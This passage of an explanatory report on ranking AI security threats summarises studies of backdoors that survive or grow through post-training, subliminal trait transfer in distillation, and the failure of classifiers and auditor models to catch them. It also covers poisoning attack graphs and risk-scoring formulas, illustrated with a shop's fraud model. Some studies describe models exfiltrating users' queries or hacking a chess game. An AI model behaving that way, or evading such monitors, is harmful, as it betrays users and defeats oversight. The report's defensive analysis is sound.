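In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the last two steps barely changed it. The other poison design had much lower final rates at the same model size, 3.2% and 0%. Two attacks with the same budget and goal can therefore differ greatly in how well they survive later training.

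Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ability tests, and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The attack's success rate was also low right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor only emerged with supervised fine-tuning, so passing a test at one stage did not rule out failure at the next.

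*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during post-training instead, and clean training removed more of it. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean coding sessions reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. The larger model retained less of the backdoor, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found, so model size alone is a poor guide to persistence.

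Some apparent cures only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad examples: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and adding instructions during training that request the bad behaviour, so that the model associates it with those instructions. Each remedy lowered misalignment in standard tests, but the behaviour could still return when a prompt contained cues from the original training. A low failure rate after clean training is therefore weaker evidence of a cure if the evaluation used only ordinary prompts.

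### When clean training makes a fault worse

Later training can also strengthen a fault. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a slight tendency to send users' questions to an attacker's server. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, which used clean data and unmodified rewards. Because the server returned correct answers, contacting it earned a higher reward. After training, the models contacted the server on 40% to 98% of inputs like those in training and on 13% to 30% of new kinds of input.

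In one run on Qwen3-8B, the rate during training stayed at zero for 144 steps and then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. The server could also influence the model's opinions. In another run, recommendations of one 3D printer brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the bias appeared even when the model did not contact the server.

When the share of poisoned examples was lowered to 2%, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify the habit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisements, though it still sent out users' questions. The attack needed outbound internet access during training, which a developer can block. Automatic review of the transcripts helped much less. In a sample of 409 responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, a standard safety classifier flagged 13, none of which had contacted the server. A language model acting as an auditor was right about only one of the 22 responses it flagged.

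Clean data can have a similar effect without any rewards. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The sequences contained no German. A second copy trained only on these sequences never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean sequences for prompts with other names or none, it answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned sequences alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

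The effect appeared in several other tests:

| Behaviour on the trigger | Model | Poisoned data alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Answers like a person from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | Small digit classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so German could go with either. The model tends to link it to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the name or the German-speaking source, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears on the trigger:

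share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the share is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the share to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and adding more of them leaves the share at 0.03.

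The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. For example, Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples.

The models were small, with 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters in the two language models and far fewer in the digit classifier. In the German test, general instruction data did not strengthen the effect. In the digit test, adding correctly labelled images of other digits lowered the error rate to 6.2%. Clarke and colleagues also describe earlier work in which clean data weakened the effect of poisoned data, including one experiment in which a trait nearly stopped passing on when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased source.

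Clean data is therefore not dangerous in general. But a batch of records may look harmless when a team trains on it alone and still do damage in the full dataset, so testing batches separately may miss the poison. The shop's feature store would mix a batch of mislabelled payments with many similar, correctly labelled ones, and this kind of contrast strengthened the poison in these experiments. The experiments did not test a fraud classifier, and the digit classifier is the nearest comparison.

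### Sideways to other models

In distillation, a common way to make a cheaper model, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, added 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total, to a teacher's fine-tuning data to make it insert biased content, such as advertisements, into its answers on one kind of task. They did not tamper with the student's training. The teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. When the researchers instead aimed the bias at many tasks, it appeared about 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks absent from both the poisoned examples and the distillation data.

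In that experiment the teacher's answers contained the bias, so an inspector could in principle have found it. A trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 result, in which a teacher instructed to prefer owls wrote number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. The preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

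Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex traits transfer between models with the same base. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In a chess test that a model could win only by hacking the game, students of a cheating teacher tried to hack it in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Transfer was usually incomplete and sometimes failed. On one difficult prediction task, a student learned nothing useful from the teacher's text except the format of the answers. It acquired part of the skill only when it could also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words.

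A teacher model can sometimes pass an attitude to a student model that doesn't share its base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a favourable attitude to a chosen person, country or religion write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed the answers that mentioned the subject. The attitude still passed to students from other model families. Filters designed for this attack removed less than 6% of the examples, and even rewriting every answer with another model did not reliably stop the transfer.

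Their results also include evidence that defences help. After training on data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan 78% of the time when asked for favourites. A filter given the details of the attack reduced this to 68%, and rewriting the answers reduced it to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the second one, although rewriting the data about the United Kingdom raised the rate from 36% to 52%. The same kinds of filter caught most of the standard attacks in their comparison. Questioning the finished models directly raised suspicion in every test of the simpler attack and in 30% of tests on a clean model, but it was much less effective when the attitude appeared only in response to a trigger.

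Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned. When the researchers varied the mix, the poison's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. For example, 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the strength of their backdoors depended on the number instead. An assessor therefore needs to know the kind of poison before deciding whether more clean data offers any protection.

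Content filters are similarly weak against subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models acquired a teacher model's preference for an animal from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and about as strongly when the text contradicted the preference. The effect for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and 18.1 with contradictory text. The paper suggests that organisations may do better to record where their data came from and to test the model that wrote it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge model could also pass a trait to a student through the scores it gave, though this worked only for some traits and students.

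Other researchers have reduced the transfer during training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, identified the direction in which a trait shifts a model's internal activity and limited movement in that direction. The share of the student's responses that were malicious fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes STIFLE, a method that finds and blocks a trait without requiring it to be identified in advance. The researchers tested STIFLE on a single 7-billion-parameter model and left trigger-dependent traits for later work.

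*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) is more sceptical and attributes the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in most of these experiments. LoRA saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Clarke and colleagues found mixed evidence. In their German test, Gemma-3-4B also learned the trait when they trained all its parameters, but in most of those runs it lost the trait again as training continued. Companies that fine-tune all of a model's parameters may therefore face less of this risk than the headline figures suggest.

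The shared feature store is the more immediate risk for the shop, where an attack needs no hidden signal. The damage to each model depends on which records it uses and cannot be estimated from the distillation experiments.

### Backward from deployment

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and it becomes a feedback loop when a company trains each new version of a model on the previous version's outputs. The two versions often share a base model, the condition under which subliminal learning has worked most reliably. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a student that was more biased than its teacher, so a fault can grow in one step of such a loop. We can't tell from a single step whether the bias would keep growing over several versions or level off.

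Reinforcement learning contains a smaller loop of the same kind, because the model learns from its own answers. In the case Lai and colleagues studied, the model copied printer recommendations into its replies, the replies earned rewards, and the preference became part of the model.

The shop has a feedback loop that does not involve a language model. Staff check only the orders that the classifier flags as suspicious. If the shop records unchecked orders as honest, a fraudulent order that the classifier passes will probably keep the wrong label until the cardholder complains. If that takes 30 days, the classifier, which retrains every hour, will have learned from the wrong label 720 times. In the meantime it may pass similar orders, which add more wrong labels. In most of the persistence experiments, the poisoning stopped and clean training followed. Here the loop can keep producing bad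 data, so further training cannot be relied on to remove its effect. Staff could interrupt the loop by checking a random sample of the orders that the classifier passes.

### Which stages deserve more weight

The evidence supports giving extra weight to failures in data collection and training, but the amount should vary, because a fixed bonus for every early failure would overstate some threats and understate others. In the studies of pretraining poisoning, the share of a planted behaviour that reached the finished model ranged from nothing measurable to more than 90%, depending on the behaviour, the design of the poison and the size of the model.

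The extra weight should be largest when developers keep training the same parameters, when the fault appears only with a rare trigger that their tests are unlikely to include, and when nothing in later training counteracts it. It should be smaller if the organisation can rebuild the model from records it trusts, or if later training targets the behaviour directly, as safety training does with harmful requests. For data processing, the weight depends on what the filters can detect. They stop conspicuous poison fairly well, but an assessor should give them little credit for stopping traits that leave no visible sign in the text.

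Base models, teachers and shared data stores deserve more weight in the ranking than a model that nothing else depends on. A teacher deserves the most weight when its students share its base model. The weight given to a shared store depends on how many models read the affected records.

Failures that begin in deployment usually don't need this addition, because an attack like evasion leaves the model unchanged. The exception is a system that learns from its own decisions. In the shop, a fraudster who gets a stolen card past the classifier may also add a payment wrongly labelled as honest to the training data, so a successful evasion can have some of the same effect as poisoning without access to the feature store.

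## How can a score include effects on later stages?

Poisoned training data has to pass through more steps than an evasive input before it harms anyone. The attack can fail at each extra step, which makes harm less likely. But if it succeeds, it may affect several models and everyone who relies on them, which makes the harm greater. A score will rank poisoning too low if it counts the steps but includes only the damage to the first component, and too high if it assumes the worst possible outcome without accounting for the steps.

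### Scoring the final effect

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) needs the least change, because the assessor already considers how each failure would affect the rest of the system and its users. The severity score only has to reflect the last of these effects instead of the first. At the shop, an assessor who considers only the relabelled payments in the feature store might give a severity of 2 out of 10, while one who also considers the cardholders who find charges they never made might give 8.

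Assessors often multiply severity by occurrence and detectability, giving a higher detectability score to failures that are harder to detect. If the relabelled payments get 3 for occurrence and 6 for detectability, the product is 36 with the lower severity and 144 with the higher. Detectability also affects propagation, because a failure cannot spread if staff catch it before the next stage uses the data. With a weekly check of the feature store, the shop might find the false labels only after 168 hourly retrainings.

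An assessor who uses another scoring system can still treat the severity of the underlying failure as a minimum score. In the solar-energy example, if each failure's severity equalled its damage rating, this minimum would raise the score for tampering with the training data from 4.4 to 7 and the score for tampering with the trained model from 5.2 to 6, reversing their order.

An assessor who scores final effects can, with enough imagination, connect almost any early failure to a disaster. Severity scores then cluster at the top of the scale and don't reflect how many other things must go wrong first.

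### Linking data faults to system hazards

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, makes the connections explicit. A team of experts divides a process into elements called nodes, then combines what each node does with guide words such as "no", "less" and "part of" to work out how the process could depart from its design. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for machines that contain learned models. It analyses three levels separately: the whole system, the lifecycle of the model, and the model's internal parts. Some guide words needed new meanings, so "less", which can mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data in the lifecycle of a model.

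Qi and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and an object-detection model to find a dock. At the system level, the team might list misclassification as a cause of collisions without being able to explain it. The lifecycle level supplies possible reasons, such as labelling mistakes, missing data or poisoning during data collection. They call a fault at the two lower levels a latent hazard, because it cannot cause an accident until it affects the vehicle's behaviour. An assessor could therefore rate a latent hazard by the system hazards it leads to, instead of giving it its own severity score. The assessor could also compare a labelling mistake with a broken camera this way, if both can end in a collision.

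Qi and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, as a first attempt to quantify these links. They also suggest a simpler guide to priority. A hazard that appears at several nodes, such as an erratic path through the water, may occur more often and so may deserve attention sooner, once the team has considered its severity. But this count depends partly on how finely the team divided the system, so splitting one node into three could triple it without making the vehicle less safe.

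### Maps of where risks enter and appear

The *SAIF Risk Map*, part of Google's Secure AI Framework, covers fifteen risks and lists the components where each is introduced, exposed and mitigated. An attacker can poison data before an organisation collects it, while it is in storage, or during processing and training. The poisoning may become apparent when engineers filter the data or evaluate the model, or only when the finished model gives wrong answers. The remedies, which are cleaning the data, controlling access to it and checking its integrity, belong early in development.

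Google considers evasion inherent in any model that has to tell inputs apart. It becomes visible only when the model is in use, but the suggested remedy comes earlier, in training, tuning and evaluation, where developers can use large and varied datasets to make the model more robust. The stage where a harm appears is therefore a poor guide to where an organisation should spend its money, even for attacks on deployed models. For ranking, the most useful part of the map is the gap between the stage where a risk is introduced and the stage where it becomes visible. If a fault stays hidden for several stages, other models and decisions can come to depend on it.

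CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Google gave the map to the coalition, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. CoSAI (2025) then assigned the risks to eight stages, from planning to maintenance. It placed poisoning in data preparation and training, and also in maintenance because poisoning can recur whenever a model is retrained. It placed evasion in evaluation and runtime.

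The number of stages CoSAI lists for a threat, 3 for poisoning and 2 for evasion, would be a poor score for propagation. CoSAI puts the stages where a risk enters, where it appears and where mitigation works best into a single list, so some stages may be there only because they are good places for a fix. The list for poisoning omits runtime, although Google's map includes the wrong answers a model gives in use. CoSAI also gives prompt injection one stage in its table of examples but two in its summary of patterns.

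CoSAI's drawing of the map also does not show certain supply-chain threats individually, because they can affect nearly every stage. Its tool for browsing the map has no scores, and the working group mentions priority levels only as a possible later addition. The maps can help an assessor decide which effects to look for, but the assessor needs another method to rank them.

### Attack graphs that include the model

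An assessor can use an attack graph to estimate how likely a whole sequence of steps is to succeed. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds such graphs from a description of a network. The usual description covers computers, programs, file permissions and connections, but not what the files are for. Overwriting a training file therefore looks the same as overwriting any other file on that machine, although it can change the decisions of a model that runs elsewhere.

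The extension adds facts about machine learning. One fact records the algorithm that produced a model, the computer that holds it, the data that trained it and where that data is. Others describe the jobs that turn raw data into features and the monitoring service that can start retraining. The program then applies rules to derive new facts. For example, an attacker who can read the model's file on its host computer gains access to the model, and anyone with access to the model gains knowledge of it. An attacker who can reach the prediction service over the network can send it queries.

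The rule for one kind of evasion has five conditions: there is an attacker, there is a model, the model is vulnerable to evasion, the attacker can see its decisions, and the attacker knows what task it performs. The rule for one kind of poisoning has ten. The first five let the attacker prepare the poison on a substitute model trained on similar data. The other five let the attacker deliver and use it: a model vulnerable to poisoning, write access to the training data, write access to the labels, continuous retraining, and the ability to send at least a few queries. A model that never retrains fails the retraining condition, so its graph would not include this path even if the data store were unprotected.

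To calculate the likelihood of an attack, the program combines the likelihoods of its steps. An AND node represents a step for which every condition must hold, and its likelihood is the product:

likelihood of AND = L1 × L2 × … × Ln

An OR node represents something the attacker can achieve by any of several routes. Adding the likelihoods of the routes would count the cases in which more than one succeeds too many times, so the formula corrects for the overlap, a procedure known as inclusion-exclusion. For two and three routes, it gives:

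likelihood of OR = L1 + L2 − L1 × L2

likelihood of OR = L1 + L2 + L3 − L1 × L2 − L1 × L3 − L2 × L3 + L1 × L2 × L3

Two routes with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4 give a combined likelihood of 0.5 + 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7. The risk at any point in the graph is then the usual product of impact and likelihood.

Facts about the network, such as an open connection, have a likelihood of 1. The likelihood for a software flaw depends on how complex it is to exploit, as rated by version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale for the severity of such flaws. The likelihood is 0.71 for low complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. Bitton and colleagues use the same three numbers for attacks on models, but base them on how well the attack works.

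The equation in the 2021 preprint seems to contain a copying error. It gives high-performance attacks a likelihood of 0.35 and low-performance attacks 0.71, so an attack that works better would be less likely to succeed. The preprint's worked example gives a low-performance attack 0.35, which makes sense. The calculations below follow the example and use 0.71 for high performance, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for low. Bitton and colleagues published the article in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2023, and the equation in that version is worth checking before implementing the method.

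### What the demonstration revealed

Bitton and colleagues tried the extension on a small network much like the shop's. A web server and a prediction service face the internet, and a second firewall separates them from the feature store, the training server and a repository of finished models. The network also includes a client application on the internet, which an attacker might control. A newly trained model goes into use every hour. The web server has a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code on it, and the feature store is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. To keep the graph readable, Bitton and colleagues included only one goal, making the model give a wrong output, and two techniques for reaching it.

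The graph contains two paths. On the first, the attacker queries the prediction service and uses the answers to craft an evasive input. The likelihood is about 0.6 and the impact of tampering is 0.33, so the risk is 0.2. On the second, the attacker connects to the web server, takes it over, uses it to reach the feature store, and injects commands that alter the training data, which poisons the model. The likelihood is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.152. The impact is 0.66, because poisoning can also deny service, so the risk is 0.1. Evasion therefore ranks first, although its impact is half that of poisoning.

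The second path is the more useful discovery because a security scan would list the flaws in the web server and the database under separate machines, with no mention of the model. Together, the flaws let an outside attacker choose what the model learns. The second firewall does not prevent this, because it has to let the web server use the feature store.

The order of the two paths is less certain. If the likelihoods came from the equation as printed, the poisoning step would have a likelihood of 0.71 instead of 0.35, and the two risks would be practically tied, at 0.203 for poisoning and 0.201 for evasion. Each likelihood for a flaw or an attack on the model is one of only three fixed numbers, although Bitton and colleagues write that attack graphs allow a "very accurate" risk assessment. In *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, Homer, Zhang and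 colleagues (2013) assigned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the same three CVSS categories. They acknowledge that true probabilities of this kind are almost impossible to obtain.

The likelihoods also assume that someone attempts an attack. Homer and colleagues set the chance of an attempt to 1 and imagine a dedicated attacker who tries every path.

### The shop's two threats

In the demonstration, poisoning has an impact of 0.66 whether the feature store supplies one model or twenty. The graph traces the attack only as far as the model. The shop's team can account for wider effects by assigning more impact points when more models are affected.

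Suppose the team gives 3 points to evasion, which lets through individual orders. It gives 2 points to false records in the feature store, 9 to an unreliable fraud classifier, and 27 to three unreliable models. The prediction service reveals its scores, so the team rates the performance of evasion as high. Evasion then scores 0.71 × 3 = 2.13. Poisoning follows the same path as in the demonstration and has a likelihood of 0.152. Its score depends on where the team stops counting:

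| Harm that the team counts | Impact points | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records in the feature store | 2 | 0.30 | 2.13 |
| Unreliable fraud classifier | 9 | 1.36 | 2.13 |
| Three unreliable models | 27 | 4.09 | 2.13 |

Only the last row puts poisoning first, although the attack is the same in all three. The order changes at an impact of about 14 points, which is more than one damaged model and less than two. (The first row uses the likelihood of the whole attack. If the team treated false records as a harm in themselves, it would leave out the final step, and the score would be 0.71 × 0.61 × 2 = 0.87, still well below evasion.)

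The total of 27 points is based on the assumption that all three models matter equally, but a customer who sees a badly chosen product recommendation loses very little. If the recommendation and returns models were worth 2 points each, the total would be 13, and poisoning would score 1.97 and stay in second place. The scores also depend on the likelihoods. If these were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35, evasion would score 2.70 and poisoning 2.92, so the large lead in the last row would nearly disappear.

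The attacker's starting point can also change the ranking. An employee who can already write to the feature store does not need to break in, so only the poisoning step remains. With one damaged model, the score is then 0.35 × 9 = 3.15, which puts poisoning first.

### Steps that depend on each other

The formula for OR nodes, as Bitton and colleagues print it, is correct only if the routes succeed or fail independently. Homer and colleagues found that this is rarely true in graphs of working networks, because different routes often begin with the same break-in. In their example, an attacker must first complete one step and can then use any of five others to reach the goal. Each step succeeds half the time. The correct likelihood is

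0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48

Treating the five routes as independent, each with a likelihood of 0.25, gives

1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76

The second calculation in effect gives the attacker five separate attempts at the first step. The shop's team would face the same problem in calculating how likely an attacker is to corrupt at least one of the three models. All three routes depend on the same break-in to the feature store, which has a likelihood of 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.433. If poisoning then works against each model independently with a likelihood of 0.35, the likelihood of corrupting at least one is 0.31. Treating the three complete routes as independent overstates it as 0.39.

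Dependence can also make a score too low. The poisoning rule requires write access to both the training data and the labels, and in the shop a single break-in provides both. A program that calculated a likelihood of 0.433 for each and multiplied them would count that break-in twice. The likelihood of poisoning would fall from 0.152 to 0.066 and its highest score from 4.09 to 1.77, so evasion would rank first again. Bitton and colleagues count each break-in once in their worked example, but their general formula for AND nodes does not guarantee this.

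As a remedy, Homer and colleagues propose handling the shared step separately. The program calculates one result for the step succeeding and another for it failing, then weights each by the likelihood of that outcome. Once the outcome of the shared step is fixed, the remaining parts of the routes are independent and the ordinary formulas apply. Large networks have many shared steps, so the program looks for the smallest set it needs to treat this way.

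Expected harm is easier to handle. If poisoning has a likelihood of 0.152 for each model and each model is worth 9 points, the expected total is 4.09 whether the models fail together or separately. The team can therefore add up the harm without knowing how the failures are related, provided the likelihood for each model is right.

### Retraining loops

Bitton and colleagues calculate a node's likelihood only after calculating the likelihood of every node that leads to it. This method fails if the graph contains a loop, such as the one in which the shop's classifier learns from fraudulent orders it has passed. Each node in the loop depends on another node in the loop, so none of their likelihoods can be calculated first.

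Loops are also common in ordinary attack graphs, and Homer and colleagues handle them by ensuring that no step can raise its own likelihood. An attacker who takes over a computer, moves to a second one and returns to the first has gained nothing by returning. Their method calculates the same probabilities as copying out every route without its loops, but avoids the copying because the number of copies may grow exponentially.

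Their solution suits access to a computer, which an attacker either has or lacks, but it suits retraining less well because each round can add more false labels. Suppose the poisoned classifier passes 20 fraudulent orders in the first week and 10% more each week than the week before. The total after four weeks is about 93, compared with 80 if the loop had no effect. The loop increases the harm without changing the likelihood that the attacker got in, so the team could leave it out of the graph and estimate the impact over a fixed period, such as the 30 days before most cardholders complain.

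### Counting each harm once

Adding the scores for every stage counts some damage more than once. For the shop, the three impacts would come to 2 + 9 + 27 = 38 points, and poisoning would score 5.76. But the 27 points already include the 9 for the fraud classifier, and the false records do most of their damage through the models that learn from them. More stages would inflate the total further, so early threats would rank higher simply because the assessor had listed more stages after them.

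The simplest remedy is to score only final harms. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as fraudulent orders and wrong forecasts of returns, and assigns impact points to each loss only once. The earlier stages then affect only the likelihood. A final harm can occur before the end of the lifecycle. If the attacker copies customers' addresses from the feature store, the leak is a harm even if no model is ever retrained, and the team should score it separately, using the break-in's likelihood of 0.433.

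*ATAG* (2025), a method for applications in which several AI agents work together, also gives an attack path the risk score of its final goal. It calculates that score by multiplying the risk scores along the path, where an agent's risk score is impact times the attack's success rate. Anyone who uses such a formula should check that it does not multiply in the impacts of intermediate steps. If two steps each have a success rate of 0.8 and an impact of 0.5, multiplying their risk scores gives 0.16, while multiplying the two success rates by the final impact gives 0.32.

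A team that scores final harms still has to decide how far to follow the effects, and it has to apply the same limit to every threat. If it follows poisoning through to all three models, it should also follow evasion into the training data, since a successful fraudulent order can end up there with the wrong label. If one successful evasion in ten eventually made the classifier unreliable, the expected impact of evasion would rise from 3 to 3.9 points and its score from 2.13 to 2.77. Evasion would score higher than poisoning's 4.09 if more than about 31% of successful evasions had this effect.

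The team can test the ranking by calculating it at two or three reasonable boundaries. If one threat comes first every time, the choice of boundary does not matter. If the ranking changes, as it does here, the team should report where it changes along with the scores. The shop therefore needs to find out how much damage the other two models could do, because the ranking depends on whether they add more than about 5 points to the classifier's 9.

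## How do schemes count the controls already in place?

The shop's scores put poisoning first, at 4.09, and evasion second, at 2.13, if the attack harms all three models equally. The scores leave out any checks the shop already makes on its training data, so poisoning may be less urgent if it makes them. Microsoft allows for existing controls in principle. An organisation may accept the risk of going without a critical control and use a compensating control to lower that risk, and it should document any guidance it cannot follow. But Microsoft gives no formula for how much a control lowers the risk, so two teams with the same control could reach different ratings.

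### Taking a share off the score

The simplest formulas remove part of the risk score. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide to ranking threats to AI agents, uses this one:

effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The risk level runs from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The mitigation status is 0 if no mitigation is in place, 0.5 if one is incomplete or untested, and 1 if one is fully working. A critical risk with a partial mitigation therefore has an effective risk of 2, the same as a medium risk with no mitigation. If several mitigations address the same threat, the assessor counts only the one with the highest status.

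In MAESTRO, a single fully implemented mitigation reduces the effective risk to zero, however serious the threat. MAESTRO counts a mitigation that blocks only some forms of the attack as partial, and it allows for residual risk even when the effective risk is zero, for example if someone later changes the firewall rules. The formula is still crude, because a control that blocks a tenth of attacks and one that blocks nine-tenths would both count as partial and halve the score.

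The formula can also count a control twice, because MAESTRO defines likelihood as the chance of an attack "given current controls". For example, a threat of critical severity that would be likely without any defences is a critical risk (4), and a partial mitigation halves this to 2. But if the assessor has already lowered the likelihood to "unlikely" because of the same mitigation, the risk level is 3 and the formula reduces it to 1.5. The threat then ranks below an unprotected medium risk. The assessor can avoid this by judging the likelihood as if the mitigation were absent, or by skipping the formula.

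Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give each control a separate effectiveness, from 0 to 1, against each type of threat. The share of the risk that remains is

remaining exposure = (1 − effectiveness 1) × (1 − effectiveness 2) × …

If one control stops 70% of attacks and another stops 50%, multiplying the shares they let through leaves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the original risk, while counting only the stronger control leaves 0.3. Multiplying is correct only if the second control still stops 50% of the attacks that get past the first, which is not true of controls that tend to fail together. It helps to rate effectiveness separately for each threat, so that a sandbox can get credit against malicious code but not against a leak of stored data. OWASP's scoring system for AI agents also includes a mitigation factor in its main equation.

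All these percentages have to come from somewhere. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a control's effect from a model of the attack instead of asking an assessor to choose a number. In their model, a system moves at random between six conditions: safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. The rates of movement depend on how fast the attack spreads and how fast the defenders detect and contain it. The model gives the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed period, and the effectiveness of the control, K, compares two such probabilities:

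K = probability of catastrophe without the control / probability with it

To account for existing controls, the assessor divides the risk by a factor K. For a warehouse robot that must stop in time to avoid a collision, K is 1.527 and the probability of a catastrophe with controls is 0.506. Without the controls, the probability would be about 0.77, so they remove roughly a third of the risk. A control that stops 70% of attacks would have a K of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

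This definition prevents the common mistake of crediting a control that protects a component the attack never touches. In that case the two probabilities are equal, so K is 1 and the risk does not change. Karim and colleagues also require assessors to model overlapping controls together, because multiplying their separate effects would count the overlap twice. The result still depends on the accuracy of the rates in the model. Karim and colleagues did not calibrate their risk scores to actual losses and recommend using them only for comparison.

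### From evidence to feasibility

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) apply fixed rules to evidence that an auditor can inspect, such as configuration files, scan reports and logs, and assign each attack technique a feasibility level. They use no percentages or probabilities. The techniques come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and mitigations for them.

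First, the assessor scores each control from 0 to 3. For query limits, 0 means no limit, 1 means a fixed limit, 2 means a separate limit for each customer, and 3 means a limit that adapts to circumstances. For poison checks on training data, 0 means no checks, 1 means occasional checks, 2 means automated checks, and 3 means continuous checks that can block the data. A control also gets 0 if the assessor finds no evidence of it.

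The next step combines controls into mitigations. The catalogue describes mitigations in general terms, so Huang and colleagues decide which specific controls each one needs and divide these into a mandatory group and a compensating group. The strength of the mitigation is the smaller of two numbers:

strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the compensating controls score 0 and 2, the strength is the smaller of 1 and 2, which is 1. An empty group counts as 3, so it has no effect.

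Finally, the strengths determine how feasible each technique is. Some mitigations are core because they block something the attack depends on, and the rest are optional. Against attacks through a model's public interface, for example, access control and query limits are natural core mitigations, while monitoring is optional. The assessor takes the first row that applies:

| Feasibility | Condition |
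|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | A core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one has at least 2 |

A single missing core mitigation therefore raises feasibility to the highest level, however good the other defences are. Missing optional mitigations can raise it only to 2.

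### Compensating controls that do not compensate

The formula for strength does not match the usual meaning of "compensating control", which is a substitute for an unmet requirement. If every mandatory control scores 3 and every compensating control scores 0, the formula gives a strength of 0, even though an organisation that has fully met the original requirements needs no substitute. If a mandatory control scores 0 and a compensating control scores 3, the strength is also 0, although this is when a substitute is needed.

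Huang and colleagues describe the compensating controls as alternative mechanisms, but in the formula they are alternatives only to each other, not to the mandatory controls. The rule in effect requires every mandatory control and at least one compensating control. This is reasonable for some defences, but a reader who knows the term "compensating control" from the payment-card standard will misunderstand the scores.

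A rule closer to the usual meaning would pair each mandatory control with its own substitute, count the stronger of the two, and then take the weakest pair:

strength = min(max(control 1, substitute 1), max(control 2, substitute 2), …)

Here a missing substitute counts as 0. The two rules give very different results:

| Mandatory controls | Compensating controls | Strength by the published rule | Strength with paired substitutes |
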